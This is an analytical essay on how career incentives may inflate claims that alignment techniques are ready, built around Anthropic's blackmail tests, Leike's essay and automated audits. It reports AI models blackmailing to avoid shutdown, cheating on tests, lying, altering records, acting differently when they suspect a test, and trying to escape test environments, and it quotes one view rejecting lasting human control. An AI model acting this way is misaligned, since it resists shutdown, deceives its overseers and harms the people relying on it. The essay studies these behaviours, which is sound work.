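# How career incentives shape claims that alignment techniques are ready for deployment

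## What it means to call an alignment technique ready

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, defines alignment as a system's tendency to apply its abilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Depending on the case, those intentions may be the developer's, the user's or society's. AI companies, universities, charities and governments all pay people to work on alignment. Some of those people may gain a job, a grant or more valuable shares when they announce that a method works. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the method needs to know how much that prospect shaped the announcement.

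An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or for checking whether it does. The most familiar training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Developers use it widely because it works, but it has the known defect that a model can learn to flatter the people rating it.

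One example of a test is automated auditing, which Jan Leike (2026) describes in *Alignment is not solved*. His team uses it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model being tested into misbehaving. A separate model then grades the transcript. Leike calls this the best measure available but "very imperfect".

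Monitoring a model's actions can limit the damage it does without changing its tendencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that looks for attempts by a model to break out of a testing environment. When the software detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Deployment means putting an AI system into operational use, which includes use inside the company as well as the public release most people picture. Developers often run a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Models used this way do substantial work. Leike says Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code by the end of 2025. An alignment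 technique can therefore be in use, and can fail, before anyone outside the company has seen the model it is meant to keep aligned.

### Readiness claims and promissory claims

A readiness claim is a statement that a technique works well enough now for people to rely on it in a system they use. Much alignment research reports results without making that claim. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems that do alignment work themselves, reports progress on ten specific failures. But the paper describes its evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment" and notes that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

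A promissory claim is a claim about what a technology will do later, made to win money, staff or permission now. Leike writes in his essay that one family of bad behaviour fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and that an AI system able to do alignment research at a human level is "in sight". An outsider with access to the models could check the first claim this week, but nobody can check the second until the system exists or fails to appear. A writer can make either claim without wanting to raise money, so whether a forecast is promissory in the full sense depends on what the speaker hopes to gain from it, which is seldom clear from the wording alone.

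Anthropic's work on blackmail by AI models shows how a measurement turns into a readiness claim. In 2025 the company published tests that placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later work on the problem. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test, and the company says that it has eliminated the behaviour from its production models. That claim covers every situation that customers will ever create, including the ones nobody has tried, but the score was measured on a particular set of scenarios.

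The gap between those two statements depends on how the model came to score zero. Anthropic's *teaching claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate considerably but did not improve the score on a separate, held-out assessment. Training on documents about principles, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, did carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is a reason to take the zero seriously. However, later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in. These kinds of failures can continue even if the blackmail score is accurate.

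### How promises act on a field

Sociologists have studied promissory claims for more than two decades in a field called the sociology of expectations. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars in the field, dates from 2002. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) proposed moving "from looking into the future to looking at the future". They asked how a forecast affects people when it is made, rather than whether it will turn out right.

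A new technology usually has no product, customers or income, so somebody has to pay for years of work first. A vivid account of what the technology will achieve gives investors a reason to fund it, researchers a reason to join and officials a reason to accommodate it. Their money and labour then go into building the thing described. Sociologists call such statements performative, meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017), a blog essay on this literature, explains that people who portray a future set off actions, such as investments, that pull it into the present.

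Promises attract the money and people a field needs, so they help shape the field they describe. This makes a promise hard to judge, because the odds that it comes true depend partly on how many people believe it. A bold forecast may attract the funding it needs to come true, and work that would have succeeded may go unfunded because its forecast was cautious. So there is a constant temptation to exaggerate, even for people who mean well. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promoters may oversell because they need to convince several audiences at once, and that results usually arrive later than anyone expected, which can produce cycles of hype and disappointment.

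Brown and Michael also use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a certainty trough to explain who trusts a finding. The people who produce it are unsure of it because they have watched experiments go wrong. Committed outsiders and competitors doubt it for other reasons. The most confident people are the users, who rely on the finding without having seen how it was produced. A funder or a release committee will often be in the users' position.

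Scientists who raise money know the doubts about their work and still speak with confidence. Brown and Michael explain this by saying that one person occupies two roles. As a researcher she is uncertain, but as an entrepreneur she uses her own findings to attract investment and speaks as a user would. She need not be lying or feel any contradiction. Entrepreneurs benefit early from a rise in share value, whether or not they ever deliver, while investors, patients and policy makers bear most of the harm if the work later fails.

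This mechanism is persuasive, but the evidence for it is rather soft. Brown and Michael drew on documents, interviews and focus groups about transplanting animal organs into people, and many of their speakers were looking back on a field that had already disappointed them. Hindsight makes early optimism look more foolish than it was. The study shows how people talk about promises and what they think promises are for, but it does not measure how much money any promise brought in.

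Believing that alignment is nearly solved can also lead people to leave the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His is a single case, and he had reached his own view of the evidence. Warnings about AI can have unintended effects too. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the companies leading the advance of AI, were each founded to some degree out of concern about its dangers.

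### The hypothesis in three links

The suspicion that career incentives lead to unsafe deployment is really three claims joined together, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Announcing readiness pays.** People who announce that a technique is ready get more money, better posts or easier permission than equally able people who report that it is not. Records of hiring, grants and share sales could show this. The link breaks if employers and funders reward a well-documented failure just as generously.
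2. **The pay changes what people announce.** The name for this is incentive bias: a systematic difference between what is announced and what the evidence supports, caused by what the announcer gains. Showing it takes a comparison between people who hold similar evidence and have different amounts at stake. The link breaks if fear of a public failure, or plain professional honesty, cancels the pull of the reward.
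3. **The changed announcements lead to worse deployment decisions.** Somebody has to believe the inflated claim and act on it. The link breaks if the people who decide on releases already discount what they hear by about the right amount, or if they would have released the system whatever anyone told them.

Critics and defenders of AI companies both tend to confuse whether a researcher gains from calling a technique ready, whether that incentive affected her report, and whether the technique works. Proof that she holds valuable shares supports only the claim that announcing readiness pays. She may still have reported her results accurately. Even if the shares influenced her report, the technique may work as well as she said, because people exaggerate true claims too. A researcher with nothing to gain can also be wrong about whether a technique works.

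Some examples also count against a simple version of the hypothesis. Leike works for a company with an obvious commercial interest in the idea that alignment is under control, yet he stated the opposite in the title of his essay. In it, he calls the alignment of systems much smarter than people "an unsolved problem" and admits that his team made little progress on one important class of tasks in 2025, despite concentrating on it. Anthropic has written that its own models "are not perfectly aligned". Such statements show that an interest does not by itself determine what people say, but they cannot show how often it distorts their claims, since a company may be frank about distant problems and still optimistic about the product it is selling today.

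### Why an early claim can be worse than none

A half-working technique may be worse than none, and announcing it too soon may do more harm than wasting people's time. Guest and colleagues give a reason to think so, which they call the dangerous valley problem.

Some systems would be profitable to deploy but carry some risk of a large-scale accident or misuse. If such a system's alignment is very poor, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If its alignment is very good, the developer deploys it and society is mostly safe. There is a middle range where deployment is worth the risk for the developer but not for everyone else, since the developer gets much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. A technique that improves a system's alignment from very poor to this middle range raises the total risk, because the developer now deploys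 the system.

As an invented example, suppose deploying a system would bring its developer $1 billion and society as a whole, developer included, $5 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and society $1,000 billion. On average, the developer gains from deployment if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%. Now suppose a new technique cuts that probability from 20% to 2%. The developer would not have deployed the system without the technique. With it, the developer deploys and has an expected gain of $0.8 billion, while society has an expected loss of $15 billion.

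The developer in that example knows the risk and accepts it because other people bear most of it. A premature readiness claim also misleads the developer about the size of the risk. Suppose the technique actually leaves the probability at 20%, but its inventors announce 2% and the developer believes them. The developer deploys on the same reasoning as before, and society's expected loss is now $195 billion. Without the inventors' claim, the developer would not have deployed and the loss would have been zero.

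Guest and colleagues discuss mistaken beliefs of this kind separately, as a false sense of security, and describe several ways they can arise. Human evaluators can mistake failure for success. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. A technique may work on current systems but fail on more capable ones, and people who see the early good results may drop precautions they will need later. Companies may also do safety work mainly for appearances.

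The valley argument assumes that the developer would otherwise have held back. If the developer was going to deploy at a 20% risk anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to, then cutting the risk to 2% is an improvement, and an exaggerated claim does not change the release decision. Companies' published safety frameworks give some reason to think that claims about techniques do change release decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Amazon undertakes not to publicly deploy a model that passes a critical capability threshold unless appropriate risk mitigations are in place, and OpenAI requires safeguards for models with "High" capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under rules like these, a company can release a model it would otherwise have withheld if it judges that the safeguards work. How closely companies follow their rules is harder to establish,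 because there are few outside assessments and no standardised external audit.

Guest and colleagues still judge alignment work very beneficial overall, and they expect that governments and others can contain the problem, for instance by licensing risky deployments. They also apply the idea of the valley beyond developers and release decisions. A regulator or a sympathetic public can relax too early, and the decision to start or continue training a very capable model can go wrong in the same way as the decision to release it.

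### How much direct evidence exists

There is almost no direct evidence on the whole chain. A direct study would collect a few hundred published claims about alignment techniques, record each author's career stage and what they stood to gain, and check some years later which claims had held up. Two searches for a study linking alignment authors' career stage to whether their claims held up found none. The second search was a single query covering preprints from 2025 onwards, so it could have missed one.

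In a small pilot reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the standard for transparency, and nine discussed their limitations substantively. These figures are rough because the sample was small and only one person coded the papers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%. Navaie has a larger sample under way, with a second coder.

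None of the five practices concerns the authors' careers, so the pilot cannot show whether incentives distorted anything. It does suggest why checking the accuracy of claims, the obvious way to find out, would be hard. Somebody other than the claimant has to test a claim before anyone can mark it as true or false, and none of these ten papers pointed to such a test. Older technologies, such as biotechnology, at least have promises that have had time to succeed or fail. Nearly all the papers in the sample admit limitations, but this frankness deserves only modest credit, because it carries little risk for an author, whereas an outside test might overturn the result.

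## Writing down exactly what is claimed

A claim is testable only if it is precise enough to turn out false, and announcements about alignment are rarely that precise. A judge therefore starts by rewriting the announcement as a single sentence, which should name the technique, the behaviour it changes, the model, the test conditions, the remaining failure rate, and the decision the claimant wants to justify.

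Suppose a company announces that it has fixed dishonesty in its coding assistant. A testable version might read: "After training with method M, version 3 of the assistant gave a false account of its own work in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions resembling ordinary customer use, so customers can let it change their code without checking." A tester can check the rate by running sessions and counting the false accounts. Writing the claim this way also shows where the argument is weak. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for an assistant whose work a programmer reads but far too high for one that works unchecked. If the announcement gives no failure rate, the judge should leave a gap in the sentence and ask the company to fill it, because a guessed rate would be the judge's claim rather than the company's.

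A failure rate also needs to be reported with the number of trials. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes other failures by AI agents in new scenarios, reports results from 20 runs of a scenario per model, with a 95% confidence interval for each rate. By the paper's formula, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Zero in 1,000 runs lowers that limit to about 0.4%, which could still mean nearly 4,000 failures if customers put the model in a million such situations. These limits account only for chance, not for differences between the test scenarios and real use.

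### Describing a model and vouching for it

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish claims that a model is safe from claims that only describe a test result. They want NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to demand more evidence for what they call frontier AI safety claims. They define such a claim as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about the reduction of its risks to society, that is liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. This last condition depends on how readers are likely to use the assertion, not on what its author intended. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, or if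 the paper making the claim reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or deceiving people strategically.

Vishwarupe and colleagues classify a claim by how a paper uses a number. A benchmark score alone is descriptive. The claim becomes normative, that is, a judgement, if the paper uses the score in its abstract, conclusion or policy section to support a deployment decision, or to argue that a danger threshold has been crossed or that the safeguards are adequate. They then distinguish five types of safety claim.

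| Type of claim | Example | What developers often leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a standard test | The prompts, the instructions to raters, the reason for the pass mark |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | The model that assigned rewards in training, the evaluation software |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure, the reason for the danger threshold |
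| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it into misbehaving | The trick prompts, the scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method, access for independent testers |

Several of these examples are bare percentages. Under the paper's rule, a percentage becomes a safety claim only when someone uses it in an argument, so a judge who reads the results but skips the conclusion can miss the claim.

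Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that the claims with the largest consequences are the hardest to reproduce, which they call an evidential inversion. For an ordinary result in image recognition, researchers publish the code, the trained model and a fixed set of test images, and relatively little depends on the result. For a conclusion about systemic risk, on which a regulator may rely, outsiders often cannot trace the method at all. The pattern is plausible, but they graded consequence and reproducibility themselves, drawing on transparency indexes, and did not count a sample of claims. There is also a good reason for some of the secrecy, since a published test for help with biological weapons could itself help someone build one. They propose that confidential reviewers see such tests, and that authors who cannot allow even this claim less.

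They ask authors to describe the test conditions by stating which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which surrounding safeguards running, and what remains uncertain. In their invented example, a submission about help with weapons, the testers never gave the model the software an agent would have, so the reviewers limit the result to uses without agents. The same example says that training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%. That is an increase, presumably the improvement they meant to describe, and the mistake shows how easy it is to misstate a result.

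### Jan Leike's post, line by line

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (22 January 2026) is a good text to practise on because he puts measurements, judgements and forecasts close together. The subtitle, that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", is a forecast with no date or probability.

Leike begins with the models of early 2025, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models were willing to blackmail people. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo about this, which he now says "didn't age well".

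The most testable claim in the post is that "agentic misalignment went to essentially 0", starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic uses the term for cases like the blackmail, in which a model working as an agent takes a harmful action against the wishes of the people it works for. Leike says the technique consisted of example data, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. He doesn't give the test conditions or the number of trials, or say what decision the result would justify.

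A judge can fill several of these gaps from the technical account that Anthropic published in May. Besides blackmail, the tests gave a model the chance to sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on scenarios built to resemble those tests. With that training, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior on the tests was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 reached zero on the tests without training on similar scenarios, so its score is much better evidence. Leike's phrase "starting with Sonnet 4.5" covers both results.

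The technique must be described with the same care. Leike writes that "simple interventions are very effective", but the ones Anthropic tried differed widely in how well they worked. The researchers trained an older model, Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, and its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. A set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well. Outsiders can test how a released Claude model behaves but cannot repeat its training, so they can check the reported zero much more easily than what produced it.

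Leike vouches for the methods in a different sentence, citing "some solid evidence that we can manage these misalignments" as reinforcement learning grows. By Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule this claim is normative, because he is saying that the mitigations are adequate. But he adds that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, he says, his team would be trying to raise its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His judgement therefore covers only models whose work people could follow in January 2026, and repeating it without that limit makes it a different claim.

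The forecast rests on Leike's plan to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks this model can then work out how to align a superintelligence, so researchers need not do that themselves. He argues that if people could solve the problem at all, a human-level automated researcher could too. A reader objected beneath the post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Small judgements also run through every stage of research, so nobody could check them separately. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate important results many times, but repeating the work would do little to catch an error that all the copies share. The objection counts against the forecast but does not affect the measured zero.

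### What an automated audit measures

Leike also reports that Claude models became much better aligned overall between May and November 2025. He bases this on automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour, while the zero comes only from blackmail and sabotage scenarios.

Anthropic released a public tool for such audits, called Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a plain-language instruction describing what to investigate, for example whether a model will blackmail someone to protect its goals. The probing agent, called the auditor, plays the users, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. The grading model, called the judge, gives scores from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts. The first release included 111 instructions, and Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional".

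Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which came out on the same day as Leike's post, has 181 instructions. Two auditor models ran every instruction against each model tested, and three judge models scored the resulting 362 transcripts for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, and about equally well, which agrees with Leike's post. Opus 4.5 was also one of the three judges, though the other two came from Google and OpenAI.

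Petri scores are better for comparing models than for declaring one safe. A score depends on how many of the audit's instructions could bring out the behaviour, and Anthropic says this number is largely arbitrary. An audit can show that Opus 4.5 deceives users less than older models do, but not how often it will deceive customers.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, Claude models said they suspected a test roughly half as often, and most models misbehaved about as much as before. That is mildly reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without saying so. Leike adds that his team removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious, and that the final model was less suspicious and less misaligned. His "best guess" is that suspicion explains little of the improvement, but he does not extend this guess to other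 companies' models.

### What other researchers mean by "aligned"

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his AI safety job, explains his optimism in *Alignment will happen by default*. He is "fairly convinced" that models are coming to do what their developers intend. He cites an experiment in which the rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He takes this to mean that models do as they are told when the instructions are clear.

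One reader answered that models lied to him every day, such as by inventing quotations from a document. Another thought that hallucination, an error with no intent to deceive, explained this behaviour well enough. They disagreed largely about the word "lying", and no test could settle that until they agreed which outputs would count. A third reader pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own report on Opus 4.5, the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to say that the task was impossible.

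Garriga-Alonso also says that people who work on a problem have "an incentive to make it seem bigger". Career incentives can therefore push safety researchers towards alarm as well as reassurance.

David Dalrymple (davidad), a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, Transformer reported. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. In the interview *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he says models have learned a good account of goodness from human literature and are "in the right basin", so further improvement will probably make them better still. He still calls the remaining risk "unacceptable". He also thinks models should be able to revise their values against their creators' opinions, and he regards lasting human control of the far future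 as an "anti-goal". A model could satisfy him and still be misaligned in the usual sense of failing to do what people intend. His estimate is therefore poor support for any particular technique, let alone for a decision to release a model.

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried. People can still check what these models do, and models that misbehave have often written out their bad reasoning. Researchers have yet to oversee a system whose work they cannot check, or to make sure it behaves well for reasons that will hold in situations they cannot inspect. Hubinger worries most about heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where acquiring resources and influence is useful. In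 early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%, and he thinks the field has barely encountered the problem yet. A score of zero on the blackmail test is little evidence about this risk either way.

Hubinger, who thanks Leike for comments on his essay, agrees with him that current models are fairly well aligned and that the hard problem is open. He also likes the plan to automate alignment research. But he doubts that people can therefore put off the hard parts, because making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of them first, and a race between companies might leave too little time. An editor could give the two essays opposite headlines, even though Hubinger and Leike don't disagree about any measurement.

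### Paper, announcement and headline

Claims about the same result can become stronger between the technical paper, the public announcement and the press coverage, so a judge should compare all three. In its technical account, Anthropic says that the 0% score for Opus 4.5 "reflects performance on our current eval suite" and does not guarantee safety in every situation. In its public announcement of the same work, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a "perfect score" and that "the models never engage in blackmail". The Next Web then reported that the company said it had eliminated the behaviour.

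The main text of the announcement leaves out some useful facts. The run of perfect scores starts with Haiku 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test, but the main text mentions such training only for Sonnet 4.5. The announcement also compares the new models with Opus 4, which blackmailed in up to 96% of cases, while the main experiments in the technical account start from an average of 22% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic does warn in the announcement that its audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions, but only near the end.

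Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied the same process in a larger sample, from university press offices. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, they compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They graded the wording of each. The scale for causal claims rose from "associated with" through "linked to", "might" and "can" to a statement that one thing causes another.

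Of the press releases, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further in applying results from animals or cells to people. Each percentage covers only the releases where the question arose (213, 182 and 105 respectively). News stories tended to match the releases. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The figures were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for applying results to people.

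The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. It also used the papers as its baseline, and some of them may have been overstated or too cautious. Releases with exaggerated advice got into the news 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Chance could explain that difference, and the gaps for the other two kinds of exaggeration were similarly small. Oddly, universities seem to have gained little coverage by exaggerating, though they may have expected more, and coverage is not the only incentive. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that causal overstatement became less common after the original study.

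The method of grading the wording of claims about British health research also works for an AI company's blog, though the two are only distantly comparable. "Scored zero on these scenarios", "never blackmails" and "we have eliminated blackmail" are increasingly strong claims, and anyone judging them can ask what new evidence came with each step.

The person who takes that step may not be the one who did the research. Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mostly responsible for exaggerated press releases, because press officers usually draft them with the scientists and need their approval. In a company, managers and executives speak about the work too. Leike runs the team that produced the zero, and in a footnote to his post he credits Jon Kutasov, the lead author of the technical account, with most of the work. A researcher may gain a reputation from a successful method while the company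 gains customers, so a judge has to know who wrote a sentence before asking what its author gains. Sending the rewritten claim to the person who ran the tests is also worthwhile. If she would not endorse it, either the judge has misread the result or the announcement overstated her evidence.

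## Career stage and the decision to announce early

The person who ran the tests usually knows the weak points of a result first. She can announce the technique now or spend a few more months trying to break it. A doctoral student with a job application due next month has different reasons to hurry than a professor with a permanent post.

### A small model of the decision

This model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for alignment researchers. An author thinks her claim is true with probability p. Announcing it now brings her a benefit B in jobs, grants or reputation, whether or not the claim is true. If it is false, there is a probability q that somebody exposes the error while it still matters to her, and she then loses L. On average, announcing now is worth B − (1 − p)qL to her.

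Her alternative is to wait and run a test that settles the question. If the claim passes, she announces it late and receives only a fraction d of the benefit, because a rival may have published first or the job may have gone to someone else. If it fails, she says nothing and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth pdB, and announcing now pays better if

B(1 − dp) > (1 − p)qL.

Suppose a technique has a 50% chance of working. Announcing now that it is ready gives a researcher a career benefit of 10, but the researcher loses 20 if the technique fails and the failure is exposed. A researcher who waits for more evidence gets the benefit only if the technique works, and values it at 80% as much because it comes later. Waiting is then worth 4 and announcing is worth 10 − 10q, where q is the chance that a failure would be exposed, so announcing is better for the researcher's career if q is below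 0.6. If a deadline cuts the value of the later benefit to 40%, waiting is worth only 2, and announcing is better if q is below 0.8.

The author's doubts about her claim make little difference to whether she benefits from announcing it. If she thinks the claim has only a 10% chance of being true, and the other numbers keep their original values, the limit on q falls only from 0.6 to about 0.51. She gets the benefit of announcing whether or not the claim is true, so even a claim that is probably false is worth making if exposure is unlikely enough. The model leaves out conscience, which most researchers have, and the harm to everyone else if a company relies on the claim to deploy an unsafe system.

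Another assumption is that a failed test is worth nothing to the author. If an employer or a journal gave her 4 for a careful account of the failure, waiting would be worth 6, and the limit on q would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. An institution can therefore discourage early announcements by rewarding careful reports of failed tests, even if it never exposes a premature claim.

AI models go out of date quickly, so a claim about an alignment technique may not be tested while the result still matters to the author's career. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within about two months in late 2025. An outside team that needs six months to test a claim about one model may finish after customers have moved to the next and the author has got her job.

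### A student, a senior scientist and an employee

The values in this table are invented. They show which circumstances push an author towards announcing early.

| Author | p | B | L | d | Announcing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a deadline | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Student with a deadline and only one paper to her name | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Senior scientist who has doubts | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
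| Senior scientist who is convinced | 0.95 | 5 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Company employee who shares the blame | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | any value |

A student often needs a result by a fixed date, such as the end of her funding or the start of the hiring season, and a later result may do little for her. This favours announcing early. But if the paper is most of her record, a refutation could end her career, which makes L larger, and doubling L halves the limit. The model does not show whether students are more reckless than other people. That depends on how employers treat a young researcher whose first big claim fails, and on her supervisor, who may make the decision for her.

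A senior scientist with a secure post can safely wait to announce a result, and one more success adds less to her reputation than it would have earlier in her career. If she has doubts, she is the most cautious author in the table. However, someone who has spent twenty years on one approach may no longer have doubts. If she is 95% sure that her claim is true, testing looks like a waste of time. She may also prefer not to run a test because a failure would count against her earlier papers as well.

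For a company employee, the next model's release date is a deadline. If she owns shares, B includes whatever the announcement adds to their value. Her managers and the company share the blame for a false claim, which in the table lowers L enough that she gains by announcing even if exposure is certain. Outsiders cannot repeat the training, which lowers q. But her colleagues use the model every day, so if the technique fails they may notice within weeks, while she still works there. A manager who has to sign off on the release may also be grateful for an early warning.

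Someone judging a claim that a technique is ready learns little from the author's job title. It is more useful to ask what deadline the author was working towards, who would have found out if the claim was wrong, and what would have happened to the author as a result.

### Four routes from reward to claim

The model describes an author who calculates which choice will bring the greater reward, but rewards can also lead to premature claims without any calculation. In the simplest case, the author deliberately overstates her results, knowing that her evidence is weaker than her words. This is hard to measure because people do not like to admit it. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed academics in the Netherlands and used a randomised method for the most sensitive questions,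 so that no single answer revealed what a person had done. It estimated that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified research, which is much worse than overstating a result, at least once in the previous three years. When asked directly, 4.0% said that they frequently published conclusions without enough support.

An author who is sincerely overconfident will make the same announcement and believe it. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true but its author puts the chance at 80%, the limit on q in the first example rises from 0.6 to 0.9. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how this happens in alignment. The value of research depends on how the future would have gone without it, which nobody can check, so people can dwell on whichever possibilities suit them. The essay's example is WebGPT, a project to let a language model browse the internet. A senior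 colleague argued that it was alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The researcher also admits to having once voted down a post that criticised alignment researchers' closeness to AI companies, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI. This is one insider's judgement in hindsight, and it is more about whether research was worth doing than whether a technique was ready.

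Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every statement in a paper is true. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a training method, none of which works, and each has a 5% chance of looking good on the test by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look good. If the team describes only that one, readers will wrongly conclude that it works. In the Dutch survey, 17.5% of the researchers to whom the question applied said they frequently left valid negative studies unpublished. The figure was 25.3% in the natural and engineering sciences.

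How a field selects who stays in it can make its research worse even if every researcher is honest. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Only one in ten of the new ideas they test is true, and they can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Careful work produces fewer false positives but takes longer. Every so often, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new one copies its methods, with small random changes, from whichever of ten randomly picked laboratories has the most credit for publications. Over time, care collapsed because careless laboratories published more and so were copied more often.

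By their formulas, a laboratory at the lowest level of care produces nearly nine times as many positive results as one at the starting level. At the starting level, a laboratory detects 80% of true ideas and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, so about 36% of its positive results are wrong. At the lowest level, it wrongly confirms two-thirds of false ideas, and about 88% of its positive results are wrong.

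Smaldino and McElreath then made a laboratory lose 100 times what a finding had earned if it failed to replicate, and care still collapsed. When half of all studies were replications, the decline was slower but did not stop. In the announcement model, a penalty of that size would deter an author who faced even a 2% chance of exposure. It fails in the simulation because the laboratories don't weigh the risk. A few careless ones avoid exposure by luck and end up with the highest scores, and newcomers copy them.

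A simulation can only show that the argument is coherent. As evidence that something similar has happened in practice, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it did not rise between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated complaints. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Alignment differs from their simulation in at least one important way, because researchers can and do publish failures. But if companies and universities hire mainly people whose methods appeared to work, the same process could occur there.

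Career incentives can lead to premature claims of readiness in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy. A rule against lying does not prevent overconfidence, but an outside test can correct an author who is sincerely wrong. A complete list of the runs a team carried out exposes selective reporting. When hiring and funding favor researchers who announce early, the effect cannot be seen in any single announcement, and only changes in hiring and funding can stop it.

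### What studies of career stage have found

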